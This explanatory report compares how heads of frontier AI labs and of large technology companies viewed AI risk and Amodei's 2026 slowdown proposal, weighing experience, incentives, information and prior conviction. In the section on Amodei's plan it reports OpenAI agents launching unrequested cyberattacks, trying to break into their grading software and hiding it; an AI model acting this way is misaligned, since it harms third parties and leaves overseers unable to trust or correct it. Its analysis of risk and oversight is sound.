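# Why heads of large technology companies and heads of frontier AI labs differ on AI risk: experience, incentives or information

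## Who is being compared, and what would each explanation predict?

The people who run the companies that build artificial intelligence, or sell the chips and computing power it needs, disagree in public about how dangerous it is. Many of the gravest warnings come from the heads of frontier AI labs, the organisations that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They worry most about loss of control, where an AI system acts against human wishes and nobody can correct or stop it. Several of them now favour a slowdown, which means deliberately developing more capable AI more slowly than is technically possible. Several established technology executives disagree with them. These are the heads of large companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon, whose main business predates the current AI models. *Divisions emerge in the tech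 industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected the idea.

People confidently offer different explanations for why heads of large technology companies and heads of frontier AI labs disagree about AI risk. The technology executives may have seen enough technology panics fade to doubt this one. Money may explain the views of one side or both. The lab heads may have seen things in unreleased models that other people have not. Or those who worry may have been worried years earlier and started labs because of it. These explanations make different predictions, some of which can be checked.

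### The leaders

| Leader and post | Founder or appointed | Took charge | Main source of revenue | Who controls the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia | Founder | 1993 | Chips for AI data centres | No controlling owner; Huang holds 3.58% |
| Satya Nadella, chairman and chief executive of Microsoft | Appointed | 2014 | Cloud computing and business software | No controlling owner |
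| Mark Zuckerberg, chairman and chief executive of Meta | Founder | 2004 | Advertising | Zuckerberg, with over 61% of votes |
| Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Alphabet and Google | Appointed | 2015 (Google), 2019 (Alphabet) | Advertising | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with 52.7% of votes |
| Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon | Appointed | 2021 | Online retail | No controlling owner; Jeff Bezos holds just under 9% |
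| Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI | Appointed | 2024 | Microsoft's | Microsoft |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | Co-founder | 2019 | ChatGPT subscriptions and access to models | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Co-founder | 2021 | Access to its Claude models | A trust that elects most of the board, together with the founders |
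| Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind | Co-founder | 2010 (chief executive until August 2026) | Alphabet's | Alphabet |
| Elon Musk, head of SpaceX (which owns the AI lab xAI) and of Tesla | Founder of SpaceX and xAI | 2002 (SpaceX), 2008 (Tesla), 2023 (xAI) | Satellite internet and launches; cars | Musk, at SpaceX |

*Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Hassabis gave up the chief executive's post in August 2026 and became the unit's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs Google DeepMind day to day and reports to Pichai. It still makes sense to count Hassabis as a lab head, because he led DeepMind for sixteen years and will stay "closely connected" to its teams, according to Pichai's announcement, quoted in *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (ANI, 2026). Altman was still OpenAI's chief executive on 1 December, when *The rate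 of change has really been astonishing* (Moore, 2026) covered his appearance on stage with Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, at the cloud business's conference. The two groups trade a great deal with each other even though they disagree.

A chief executive doesn't necessarily have the last word at his company. According to Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2025, Page and Brin own most of a class of stock that carries ten votes a share, so together they can outvote every other shareholder, including Pichai, the chief executive. Zuckerberg alone can do the same at Meta, according to a shareholder resolution, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Huang founded Nvidia and has led it for over thirty years, but his stake is less than half that of the fund manager BlackRock, which holds 7.43%, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report*. Amazon's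 directors and executives together hold 8.9%, and Star-Telegram's *Who owns Amazon?* (2026) shows that nearly all of that belongs to Bezos.

The two groups overlap at some companies. Alphabet took more than 70% of its 2025 revenue from advertising, which makes it an established company, but it also owns Google DeepMind, and the head of that lab has reported directly to Pichai since August. Meta also depends on advertising and trains frontier models, in a division that Zuckerberg named Meta Superintelligence Labs. In the company's third-quarter 2025 results, he said the division was "off to a great start" (Meta, 2025). Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and now builds models at Microsoft. Musk heads companies of both kinds.

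Sorting people by their company's main business puts Pichai and Zuckerberg with the established executives and Musk in both groups. That rule is defensible, but it affects the comparison. If Zuckerberg were counted as a lab head because his company trains frontier models, the contrast between worried lab heads and calm incumbents would be less clear, since he opposes a slowdown.

### What "attitude to AI risk" mixes together

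A leader may have views on how likely an AI disaster is, which disaster to worry about, and what companies or governments should do. We can't infer the others from one of them, so the single scale from calm to frightened that people often use doesn't fully describe a leader's attitude to AI risk.

Few of the ten have estimated how likely an AI catastrophe is, so there is little to compare. Pillay (2025), in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*, reported Musk's estimate of a 20% chance that AI annihilates humanity. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a statement in May 2023 that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing commits them to the view that the risk deserves serious effort, but a person could hold that view whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%. Pichai's remark at a Paris summit in February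 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out" contains no estimate of catastrophe.

Then there is the question of which harm a leader has in mind. Four come up again and again:

- loss of control, where the AI system itself is the problem;
- misuse, where a person or a state uses AI to do damage;
- job losses;
- concentrated power, where a few companies or governments hold the strongest systems and everyone else has to live with their decisions.

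In extreme cases, loss of control and misuse can both be existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Concentrated power might also be an existential risk if it lasted.

Altman has emphasised three of the four at different times. In a 2015 blog post, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a December 2024 article in the newsletter Obsolete, noted that the only downside he specified in a September 2024 essay was a changing labour market. In July 2026, he told an interviewer that the biggest current risk was AI authoritarianism, according to a Chinese summary by 茄子 (2026), *奥尔特曼最新访谈*. He expressed some concern each time, so asking only whether he is "worried about AI" would miss the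 change in which risk he emphasised.

The harm a person fears most affects which remedies look sensible to them. Zuckerberg told an interviewer in January 2025 that the best way to keep AI from getting out of control was to make it "pretty equally distributed", and Pillay linked this to Zuckerberg's case for open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Releasing models this way is a safety measure to someone who mainly fears that one company or government will hold all the power, but it looks more like a danger to someone who fears loss of control, since nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

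The public quarrel is mostly about policy, and the positions are more varied than "for" and "against". Huang wants no new laws because he thinks market forces already push companies to be careful. Hassabis has proposed a standards body for frontier AI, probably funded by industry and modelled on the body that polices American stockbrokers. Musk doubts that officials without deep technical knowledge can judge a model, and told *The Economist* that competitors should get a week or two to examine each other's models.

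Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Amodei have both said that AI could be catastrophic, but they disagree on policy. Schmidt, who has used the phrase "existential risk", argued in November 2024 for racing China to build human-level AI, while Amodei now wants the leading companies to slow down together. They disagree partly because they stress different harms. Schmidt talks mainly about misuse, and a country that fears how an enemy would use AI has a reason to build it first. Building it first is much less reassuring if the system itself may slip out of control.

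### Four explanations

One possible explanation is that people with long experience in the technology industry learn to discount alarm, because they have seen many predictions come true late or on a smaller scale than promised. If this is right, views should vary with years in the industry within each group as well as between them, so the veterans among the lab heads should be calmer than the newcomers. The kind of experience might matter as much as the length, because people learn different lessons from decades of selling products than from decades of AI research. Time in the top job, which the table records, is only a rough measure of either. It also doesn't separate the two groups neatly, since Hassabis had been running DeepMind for four years when Nadella took over Microsoft.

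The first explanation outsiders give is incentives. This explanation depends on revenue exposure, meaning how much a company's income would rise or fall if AI development slowed or governments regulated it, and on who owns and controls the company. Nvidia's board set a top revenue goal of $190 billion for executives' bonuses in the financial year 2026, and an automatic adjustment cut the goal to $160 billion after the United States tightened export controls on a single product line. Performance pay made up 96% of Huang's target pay that year. Amazon appears less exposed. MarketBeat (2026) reported that its cloud arm's AI revenue was running at just over $15 billion a year, compared with total company sales of $716.9 billion in 2025. The incentive explanation therefore predicts that Huang will be more hostile to a slowdown than Jassy, even though both belong to the established group. It also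 predicts that a leader's views will change when his financial exposure changes, and that people with similar knowledge will hold different views depending on whether they have a stake.

Financial incentives could lead a lab head either to stress AI risk or to play it down. Talking about danger might advertise the product's power, or lead to rules that only rich companies can meet. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public come to serve the companies they govern. But talking about danger might also frighten investors and bring on regulation that hurts the lab. If both alarm and calm count as signs of self-interest, the incentive explanation predicts nothing, so anyone who holds it has to say which one they expect before looking at the evidence.

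The newsletter Obsolete argued that if fear of extinction served the big technology companies, their heads should be spreading it, but in late 2024 Musk was the only one who stated the risk outright. This seems a strong reply to the idea of an industry-wide conspiracy. It is weaker against a narrower suspicion, raised by one reader in the comments, that companies with different market strategies gain from different messages. Alarm could help a lab that keeps its models closed, while calm could help a company that sells chips to everybody.

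According to the information explanation, lab heads worry more because they know more. Their knowledge comes from technical proximity, meaning how close a person is to the training and testing of the newest models, including unreleased ones. People with the same access should then agree, whatever their employer earns, and sharing the evidence should narrow the gap. Zuckerberg, whose own company trains frontier models, should sound more like Altman than like Huang. Amodei's September plan may soon provide a better test. It would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to frontier labs, with office space, badges and company laptops, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to it. The information explanation would gain support if evaluators who arrive unconvinced come to share the lab heads' concern, and lose support if they remain unconvinced.

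Prior conviction, a view on AI risk that a person held before taking the job that might seem to explain it, can be mistaken for any of the other three explanations. If people who already feared AI were the most inclined to found labs focused on it, worry would be associated with a lab's revenue, access to unreleased models and a fairly short career at the top of a big company, even though none of these caused it. This explanation predicts that the views should appear in the record before the job does and should survive changes in the job. Altman's 2015 post fits, since he wrote it nearly a year before OpenAI's formal founding.

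This explanation is hard to test for Huang and Zuckerberg, though. Huang took charge of Nvidia in 1993 and Zuckerberg of Facebook in 2004, long before anyone was asking chief executives about rogue AI, so there is probably little record of what they thought about it before they took those jobs. Checking earlier views works for lab founders and perhaps for the appointed executives. The explanation also leaves open where the early conviction came from.

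The four explanations can account for different parts of the disagreement. Access to unreleased models most directly affects how likely a leader thinks disaster is, while revenue most directly affects which laws he would like. A leader could privately think the danger is high because of what he has seen, and still argue against regulation because of what it would cost his company.

### Why the test is hard

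Ten people is a very small sample, so one person's change of mind can create or erase a pattern. The differences among them are also hard to separate, because all four appointed leaders in the table work for established companies and every lab head is a co-founder. Leaving Musk aside, Huang and Zuckerberg are the only founders who do not also head a company built around AI models, so any claim about how founders in general, as distinct from lab heads, think about AI rests on those two.

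Amodei and Jassy both took charge in 2021, so time in the top job cannot explain any difference between them, but nearly everything else could. Amodei left OpenAI to co-found a company that presents itself as the safety-minded one, makes its money from AI models and works with unreleased systems every day. Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business from 2006, as Boardroom Alpha's *Amazon.com Inc (AMZN) 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) records, and now leads a company that is mostly a retailer. Comparing the two cannot show which of these differences matters. It would be more useful to study someone who changes jobs, or two people who have the same access to unreleased systems but different employers.

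The evidence also consists mostly of statements, which may not match what the speakers believe. Chief executives face no penalty for much of what they say about AI, whether or not it is true. Some of their statements are also hard to interpret. A 2023 magazine profile that Obsolete quotes reports that Huang told the writer he had never worried about the technology, and that he told an audience no AI should be able to learn "without a human in the loop". Silence is even harder to interpret. Jassy praised AI at length in his 2024 letter to shareholders and did not mention extinction. He might have left it out because he thinks the risk is absurd, or just as easily because he thinks a shareholder letter is the wrong place to discuss it.

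Private remarks only partly solve this problem, because they reach the public second-hand. Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* describes a 2014 meeting in which Zuckerberg tried to get Musk to tone down his warnings, partly because he was concerned about the impression they would leave on lawmakers. That concern gave Zuckerberg a reason to want the warnings to stop even if he thought they were false. An employee at one of the leading AI companies told Obsolete that talk of extinction there was "usually" a matter of "genuine concern". This is some evidence of sincerity, but the employee is anonymous and works for an interested party. Obsolete guessed that lab founders' statements from a decade ago, when they had much less to protect, come closest to what they really thought at the time.

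## What have the two groups said about AI risk in 2026?

At the start of 2026, Amodei thought a slowdown was impossible. In January he published a 38-page essay warning of a "real danger" that superhuman intelligence would do civilisation-scale damage, as Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But he thought autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, according to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. By September he had changed his mind, and his call for a slowdown split the industry's best-known leaders.

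Others had made the call before Amodei, but unlike him, none of them could commit a leading lab to anything. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in early September with a public warning.

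### Amodei's plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Amodei published on 12 September 2026, explains why he changed his mind. One of the two reasons he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He feared that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could move too fast for anyone to understand and control the results.

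His other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and that were unrelated to their task. They also tried to break into the software that graded them. According to Puel, they hid what they had done.

The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worried about a more capable swarm with the same tendencies. Within six to twelve months, he wrote, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He didn't treat this as OpenAI's problem alone, since milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own. People in this debate rarely put a date on their fears. His warning will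 still be hard to check, because he described what a swarm could do, and an undamaged internet in September 2027 wouldn't prove him wrong.

His plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators with the access of employees check whether each frontier company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help to assess both its finished models and the way it trains them. Amodei compared this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else, and he asked governments to require it of the other frontier companies.
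2. **Coordination within democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

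Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. When people first proposed a slowdown in 2023, he thought it made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He wrote that studying them for that purpose would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do behave in ways worth studying. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. So he supports pacing partly because the danger has grown and partly because extra time has become more useful.

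Amodei also wanted more time for politics. In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. Slower development of frontier AI would give the public longer to argue about how to use the technology.

Amodei wanted companies to act together because of competition. He wrote that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom on safety, and that a coordinated slowdown would let labs do the safety work without giving up their commercial advantage or America's lead. A slowdown that preserves everyone's position also benefits whoever is ahead, which is a reason for suspicion. Anthropic's own commitment in September covered only the evaluators. Puel called the commitment modest, though no lab had made one like it alone before.

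### The lab heads who agreed

Altman and Musk backed the essay almost immediately. Altman's view on pacing was close to Amodei's. He expected progress to remain rapid but thought it should be slower than it could be, because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) have significant costs. He said these measures were well worth their costs and, as Huamani reported, that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness."

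OpenAI had moved in this direction a few days before Amodei's essay appeared, when Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, published a post in favour of mandatory national safety requirements. Lehane also wanted countries to agree on how to decide when development "should slow or stop". *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Altman called for a compact between Washington and Beijing and said that OpenAI was collaborating with Anthropic and Google. Altman's support for binding rules was a change from his earlier argument that regulation would hinder AI companies.

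Musk reposted the essay, writing "Dario is right", and later added that he had been warning about AI for a long time. His comments endorse the general idea but don't show which parts of the plan he would accept. When he suggested over the summer that competitors should inspect each other's models, he also expressed a low opinion of what government officials can judge. That view fits awkwardly with a plan that relies on governments.

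Hassabis was more guarded. He said the direction was correct and that "the details need working through". This is agreement that the leading labs should be more careful together. It doesn't show whether he would accept a legal limit on how quickly Google DeepMind improves its models, which is the sort of detail that would require his employer to give something up.

### Zuckerberg and Huang reply

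On 15 September, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, interviewed Amodei and Huang during one keynote at Dreamforce, the company's annual conference in San Francisco. Amodei said that when a rival has a safety incident, an AI company should look at its own record, even if it believes that record is the best. He gave the example of a carmaker whose rival has had a problem, perhaps with its brakes. Later in the keynote, Huang said that the industry needed no new laws or regulations (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). Benioff afterwards took a position between theirs, saying that the labs can set their own pace but somebody must hold them accountable.

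Zuckerberg replied on X the same day. He argued that competition and legal liability already give each company enough reason to act on safety by itself, according to CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026). On competition, he argued that people won't want an agent that is misaligned with them, meaning one that doesn't do what they ask. A lab that wants customers therefore has to fix the problem, in his view, as Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*.

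He also offered Meta as an example. The company had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe and secure, and "we didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would", he wrote in a post quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He urged companies to spend most of their computing power on serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. Zuckerberg and Amodei therefore both see a race to automate AI research as a safety problem, but Zuckerberg thinks each company should just decline to join it.

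His argument about customers works best for faults that customers can see and dislike. An assistant that ignores instructions will lose users. But the agents in the Hugging Face incident harmed someone other than the customer, and a customer who gets good results may never learn what an agent did to a stranger's computers. Liability is supposed to cover such harm, but it usually applies after the damage is done, and it works badly if the damage is greater than the company can pay for.

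In August, Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of state attorneys general that it had misled consumers about the harm its social media platforms could do to children and teenagers, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). Meta faced this liability only after the alleged harm, so the example offers little reassurance to anyone who fears an irreversible loss of control over AI.

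The Muse delay is better evidence for his side, since it shows that a company can hold something back without a treaty. But Meta delayed a product, while Amodei wants labs to limit how quickly the underlying models improve. A lab that did this alone could fall behind permanently.

Zuckerberg held to his position in an NBC interview later that month, saying there was no need for "some kind of industrywide coordination" because a lab that sees a problem can take whatever time it needs internally. Reuters also quoted him complaining of "a lot of rhetoric that is filled with doom". He was "quite optimistic", and he thought the main problem for developers to work on was making AI understand what its users want and handle that knowledge discreetly.

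Huang went further on CBS, within a week of Dreamforce. He put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0%, as Hong (2026) reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. He called predictions of catastrophe by then irresponsible and said they had no basis in science.

Huang's 0% referred only to the end of the world by 2030, not to the decade after. Amodei's September essay did not predict the end of the world by then either. The earliest danger it put a date on was a hijacked internet, a disaster humanity would survive. Both men could easily be right about the next four years.

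Huang also told CBS that concerns about AI safety were legitimate, which readers who know only his 0% remark probably don't realize. He wanted AI companies to assign engineers to safety and to verifying that systems do what they should. He also thought there should be a limit on speed: "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should."

His charge about motives was the harshest part of the interview. He said it made no sense for the people building AI to spread fear about it, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he added that he didn't know what their motives were. This inference is weak, because a person may build something they fear if they expect others to build it anyway, and less carefully. Amodei gives roughly this reason when he writes that AI could end up in the hands of authoritarian powers if labs like his abstained. That belief is very convenient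 for the head of a lab and may be wrong, but someone who holds it can build AI and warn about it without a hidden motive.

Hong also quoted Huang saying that the labs were really "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". Taken literally, this is wrong about Amodei and Altman, since Amodei asked governments to make other companies accept evaluators and OpenAI asked for mandatory national requirements. But the complaint has some basis, because competition law restricts what rival companies may agree among themselves, and a joint limit on progress could well break it. Amodei's essay acknowledges this legal difficulty.

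President Trump had already rejected calls for more AI regulation, arguing that existing criminal and civil law could deal with the problem. Huang was therefore defending the American government's policy, while the lab heads were asking the government to change it.

### Nadella in the middle, and two men who are hard to place

Nadella answered Amodei before Huang or Zuckerberg did, in a post on X on 13 September. He wrote that AI is "not worth pursuing" unless it helps humanity and remains under human control. He said Microsoft welcomed the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right" (alignment means making a model's behaviour match what people intend and value). He also welcomed embedded evaluators and other attempts to turn talk about safety into working mechanisms, according to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*.

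Nadella objected to who would control the effort. He wrote that control could not rest with "a handful of entities" and had to include a broad range of companies, countries and fields, including academia. This was a substantive disagreement with Amodei's plan, which gives frontier labs a large part in setting standards and limits. Nadella had already said in June that a few powerful companies must not control AI's future, as Okemwa (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO warns AI's future can't be monopolized*.

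The rest of the post was about how Microsoft thinks the AI business should work. Nadella wanted the benefits spread across countries, communities and companies, with room for both closed and open-source models. He wanted every firm to keep control of its own knowledge and be able to build it into models it controls, so that it doesn't depend on one AI provider. He also promised a code of conduct for Microsoft's own models and said the public could comment on the code. Some of this is about safety and some of it describes what Microsoft would like to sell, and it is difficult to separate the two.

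Nadella is an established technology executive, but on pacing and evaluators he sounded more like Amodei than Huang. He didn't estimate how likely a disaster is or commit Microsoft to a particular speed limit. Later in September he complained that the AI industry was "way too self-obsessed" and said that ordinary people want to see benefits (Endicott, 2026, *Microsoft's CEO admits the AI industry is self-obsessed*). That remark suggests he would rather talk about something other than the danger, but it is compatible with thinking the danger is real.

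Pichai and Jassy featured much less in the argument. Reuters named Hassabis among Amodei's supporters but did not name Pichai, who runs the company that owns Google DeepMind. Hassabis's support doesn't show that Pichai agrees, because they have different jobs and Hassabis spoke only about a general direction. When Politico described the opposing camps at the end of September, it put Amodei and Altman on one side and Huang and Zuckerberg on the other, and placed neither Pichai nor Jassy in either camp. Both may have made comments that drew less attention. Running a large technology company is not enough reason to count them as sceptics, and their positions on the September plan are best treated as unknown.

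### From the White House lunch to December

The two sides met at the White House on 29 September. Over lunch, Huang and other technology leaders questioned Amodei about his public warnings, and he replied that honesty was important, according to people who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. Stan (2026) relayed the account in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* and noted that her outlet had not verified it. The executives had just agreed to sign a statement of principles on AI safety. Afterwards they gathered around Trump outside the building to present a united industry.

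If the account is accurate, Huang and Amodei each said roughly the same thing in private as in public. This counts a little against the idea that their disagreement is an act, since neither was speaking to voters or customers. But the evidence is weak, because the sources were anonymous and may have had their own reasons for wanting the story told, and executives at a White House lunch can expect someone to repeat what they say. Amodei would also have given the same answer whether he was sincere or calculating.

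The camps were able to work together on the statement itself. Zuckerberg drafted it and Huang helped win the labs' support for it, according to the Politico report that Stan cited. Huang has also led a campaign to rename AI "super intelligence", which Trump has made the executive branch's preferred term. The name may just be good marketing for a chip company. Still, unlike some sceptics, who reassure people that AI will stay weak, Huang expects it to be very powerful and expects companies to keep it safe.

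By late November, some of Amodei's critics were criticizing him on different grounds. Axios reported that top AI executives were pushing back against the view, which it described as common inside Anthropic, that humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and said he had consistently argued that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, took neither side, arguing that nobody had voted for what any of the AI companies are trying to build. In September, Huang had accused the lab heads of making AI sound too dangerous, while the complaint in November was that Anthropic trusted AI too much. It would be hard for one person to hold both views, though different people may have made the two accusations.

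Amodei returned to his plan on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. Speed limits would keep AI from taking over its own improvement completely, and the law would also pace the frontier as a whole. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei announced further voluntary steps. He also wanted the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls, which have already reduced Nvidia's sales.

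Amodei also opposed stopping or pausing AI. He argued that this was "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He even put some faith in market forces. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice that attracts good recruits, he wrote, competitors become much more interested in it, an effect he compared to Adam Smith's invisible hand. Zuckerberg could have agreed with most of that passage. Amodei differs from him in thinking that competition also pushes companies away from responsible practices, and that the law has to make up for this.

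In a December essay called "The Two Frontiers of Intelligence", Nadella argued that most companies don't need the world's smartest model, as Hunt (2026) reported in *Microsoft's CEO thinks AI's future depends on a single outcome*. Hunt found the argument strong but also convenient for Microsoft, which sells the AI assistant Copilot. If Nadella is right, a slower frontier would do little harm to most of Microsoft's customers, which may be one reason he can welcome pacing more easily than Huang can.

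### Where they differ and where they agree

The two sides sound furthest apart on the probability of catastrophe, but their statements about it are the hardest to compare. Huang gave a number that covers only the period to 2030, while Zuckerberg expressed a general attitude. Amodei gave no percentage in his two essays on pacing, and in the second he objected to treating the danger as having fixed odds. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". That may be close to Huang's view of the size of the risk, but Amodei makes it depend on precautions that the industry hasn't yet taken. Huang and Zuckerberg seem to expect companies to take the necessary precautions in the ordinary course of business.

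The two groups also differ less in their slogans about speed than in their policies. Amodei and Altman want progress that is slower than it could be but still fast, and Huang wants to go no faster than is safe. The groups disagree about who should decide when a company is going too fast. Huang and Zuckerberg leave that judgement to each company, whereas Amodei wants outsiders on site and limits that also bind competitors.

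The two groups differ most clearly over new laws. Amodei has published an outline of a statute, and OpenAI has asked for mandatory national requirements. Huang wants no new laws, and Zuckerberg relies on companies' existing liability. Nadella wants many more people to have a say in how the world governs AI, which might or might not mean legislation.

The two sides don't quite correspond to lab heads and established technology executives. Of the five who run large established companies, two rejected a coordinated slowdown, one welcomed pacing with conditions, and two have unclear positions. The contrast between the groups in 2026 therefore depends heavily on Huang and Zuckerberg.

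The two groups largely agree on several points. Amodei, Altman, Huang, Zuckerberg and Nadella all say that companies are responsible for making their systems safe and should take the time to fix safety problems. None of them wants to stop building AI. Outside checking also has some support on both sides. Nadella welcomed embedded evaluators, and Amodei wrote that the White House accord, which Zuckerberg drafted, recommends similar steps across the industry.

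## Did their views come before their jobs, and have they changed since?

Most of the men who took sides in September 2026 had been talking about AI risk for years, and some had started before they ran an AI company. A company's interests can't have produced an opinion older than the company, though they may have changed how forcefully its owner expressed it. Around the end of 2024, Lovely collected many of the statements in the table because he thought the press had neglected what the heads of the biggest technology companies said about extinction. Several of the statements are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work.

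| Leader | Date | Post at the time | What he said or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | October 2013 | Biophysics researcher at Stanford | Debated AI risk and doubted a standard disaster scenario |
| Amodei | July 2017 | Safety researcher at OpenAI | Extinction is possible but not the default; he isn't trying to slow AI |
| Amodei | October 2023 | Chief executive of Anthropic | 10 to 25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe |
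| Amodei | November 2024 | Chief executive of Anthropic | Slowing down is "the last thing we wanna do" |
| Altman | February 2015 | Head of Y Combinator, which funds start-ups | Superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity; governments should regulate it |
| Altman | January 2023 | Chief executive of OpenAI | The bad case is "lights out for all of us" |
| Altman | November 2023 | Chief executive of OpenAI | Doesn't expect extinction; current models need no heavy regulation |
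| Altman | December 2024 | Chief executive of OpenAI | AGI will come sooner than most people expect and matter much less |
| Musk | By 2015 | Head of Tesla and SpaceX | Superintelligence is "our greatest existential threat" |
| Musk | March 2023 | Head of Tesla and SpaceX | Signed a letter asking for a six-month pause |
| Musk | February 2025 | Also head of xAI | 20% chance of annihilation |
| Hassabis | By 2014 | Head of DeepMind | With his co-founders, demanded an ethics board before any sale |
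| Zuckerberg | 2016 | Head of Facebook | Fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid |
| Zuckerberg | April 2024 | Head of Meta | No existential danger from the next year's models |
| Nadella | February 2023 | Head of Microsoft | Runaway AI would be "a real problem" |
| Nadella | June 2023 | Head of Microsoft | "Not at all worried" about AGI arriving |
| Pichai | April 2023 | Head of Alphabet | The downside is that humanity loses control |
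| Pichai | February 2025 | Head of Alphabet | The biggest risk could be missing out |
| Huang | November 2023 | Head of Nvidia | AI is no different from a microwave |
| Huang | September 2026 | Head of Nvidia | Labs that feel out of control should pause or pace their work |

### Warnings older than the companies

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) used dates like these in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* to answer cynics who say that the labs talk about extinction to serve their own interests. He wrote that the lab heads were giving "the exact same warnings" when they had no companies to promote, and that many of them started warning before they had any job in AI. So they can't have invented the danger to help companies they hadn't yet founded.

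The logic is sound, but the phrase "exact same" is too strong, as Alexander's first piece of evidence shows. On 27 October 2013, Amodei met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that worked on making very powerful AI safe. According to the transcript released by MIRI (2014), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, had called the meeting because he, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science student, kept agreeing that MIRI had a bad strategy.

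Amodei spent much of the conversation doubting Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky described an AI that learns to please people by making them smile and, once powerful enough, covers the universe with smiley faces. Amodei thought this was a strange design. The AI would need a detailed understanding of what makes people happy to make them smile at all, so he wondered why anyone would have given it such a crude goal. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would understand the difference between happy people and smiley faces perfectly well, but its programmers would have misunderstood what it was aiming at.

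Amodei also suggested that many potentially world-ending AIs would get basic facts wrong and fail before they could do much harm. According to MIRI's summary of the disagreements, he and Karnofsky thought it fairly easy to rally people behind safety, while Yudkowsky thought it hard. In 2013 Amodei took the question seriously enough to argue about it for 62 pages, but he wasn't issuing warnings.

Dario Amodei was one of two people on OpenAI's safety team when he gave the interview *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017). He said he could see no reason in principle why a powerful AGI couldn't destroy humanity if people handled safety badly enough. But he rejected the view, which he attributed to people at MIRI, that this was the likely outcome. He thought it might be more than 50% likely that researchers would see how to make AGI safe as they got closer to building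 it. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is worth doing even if the house never burns down.

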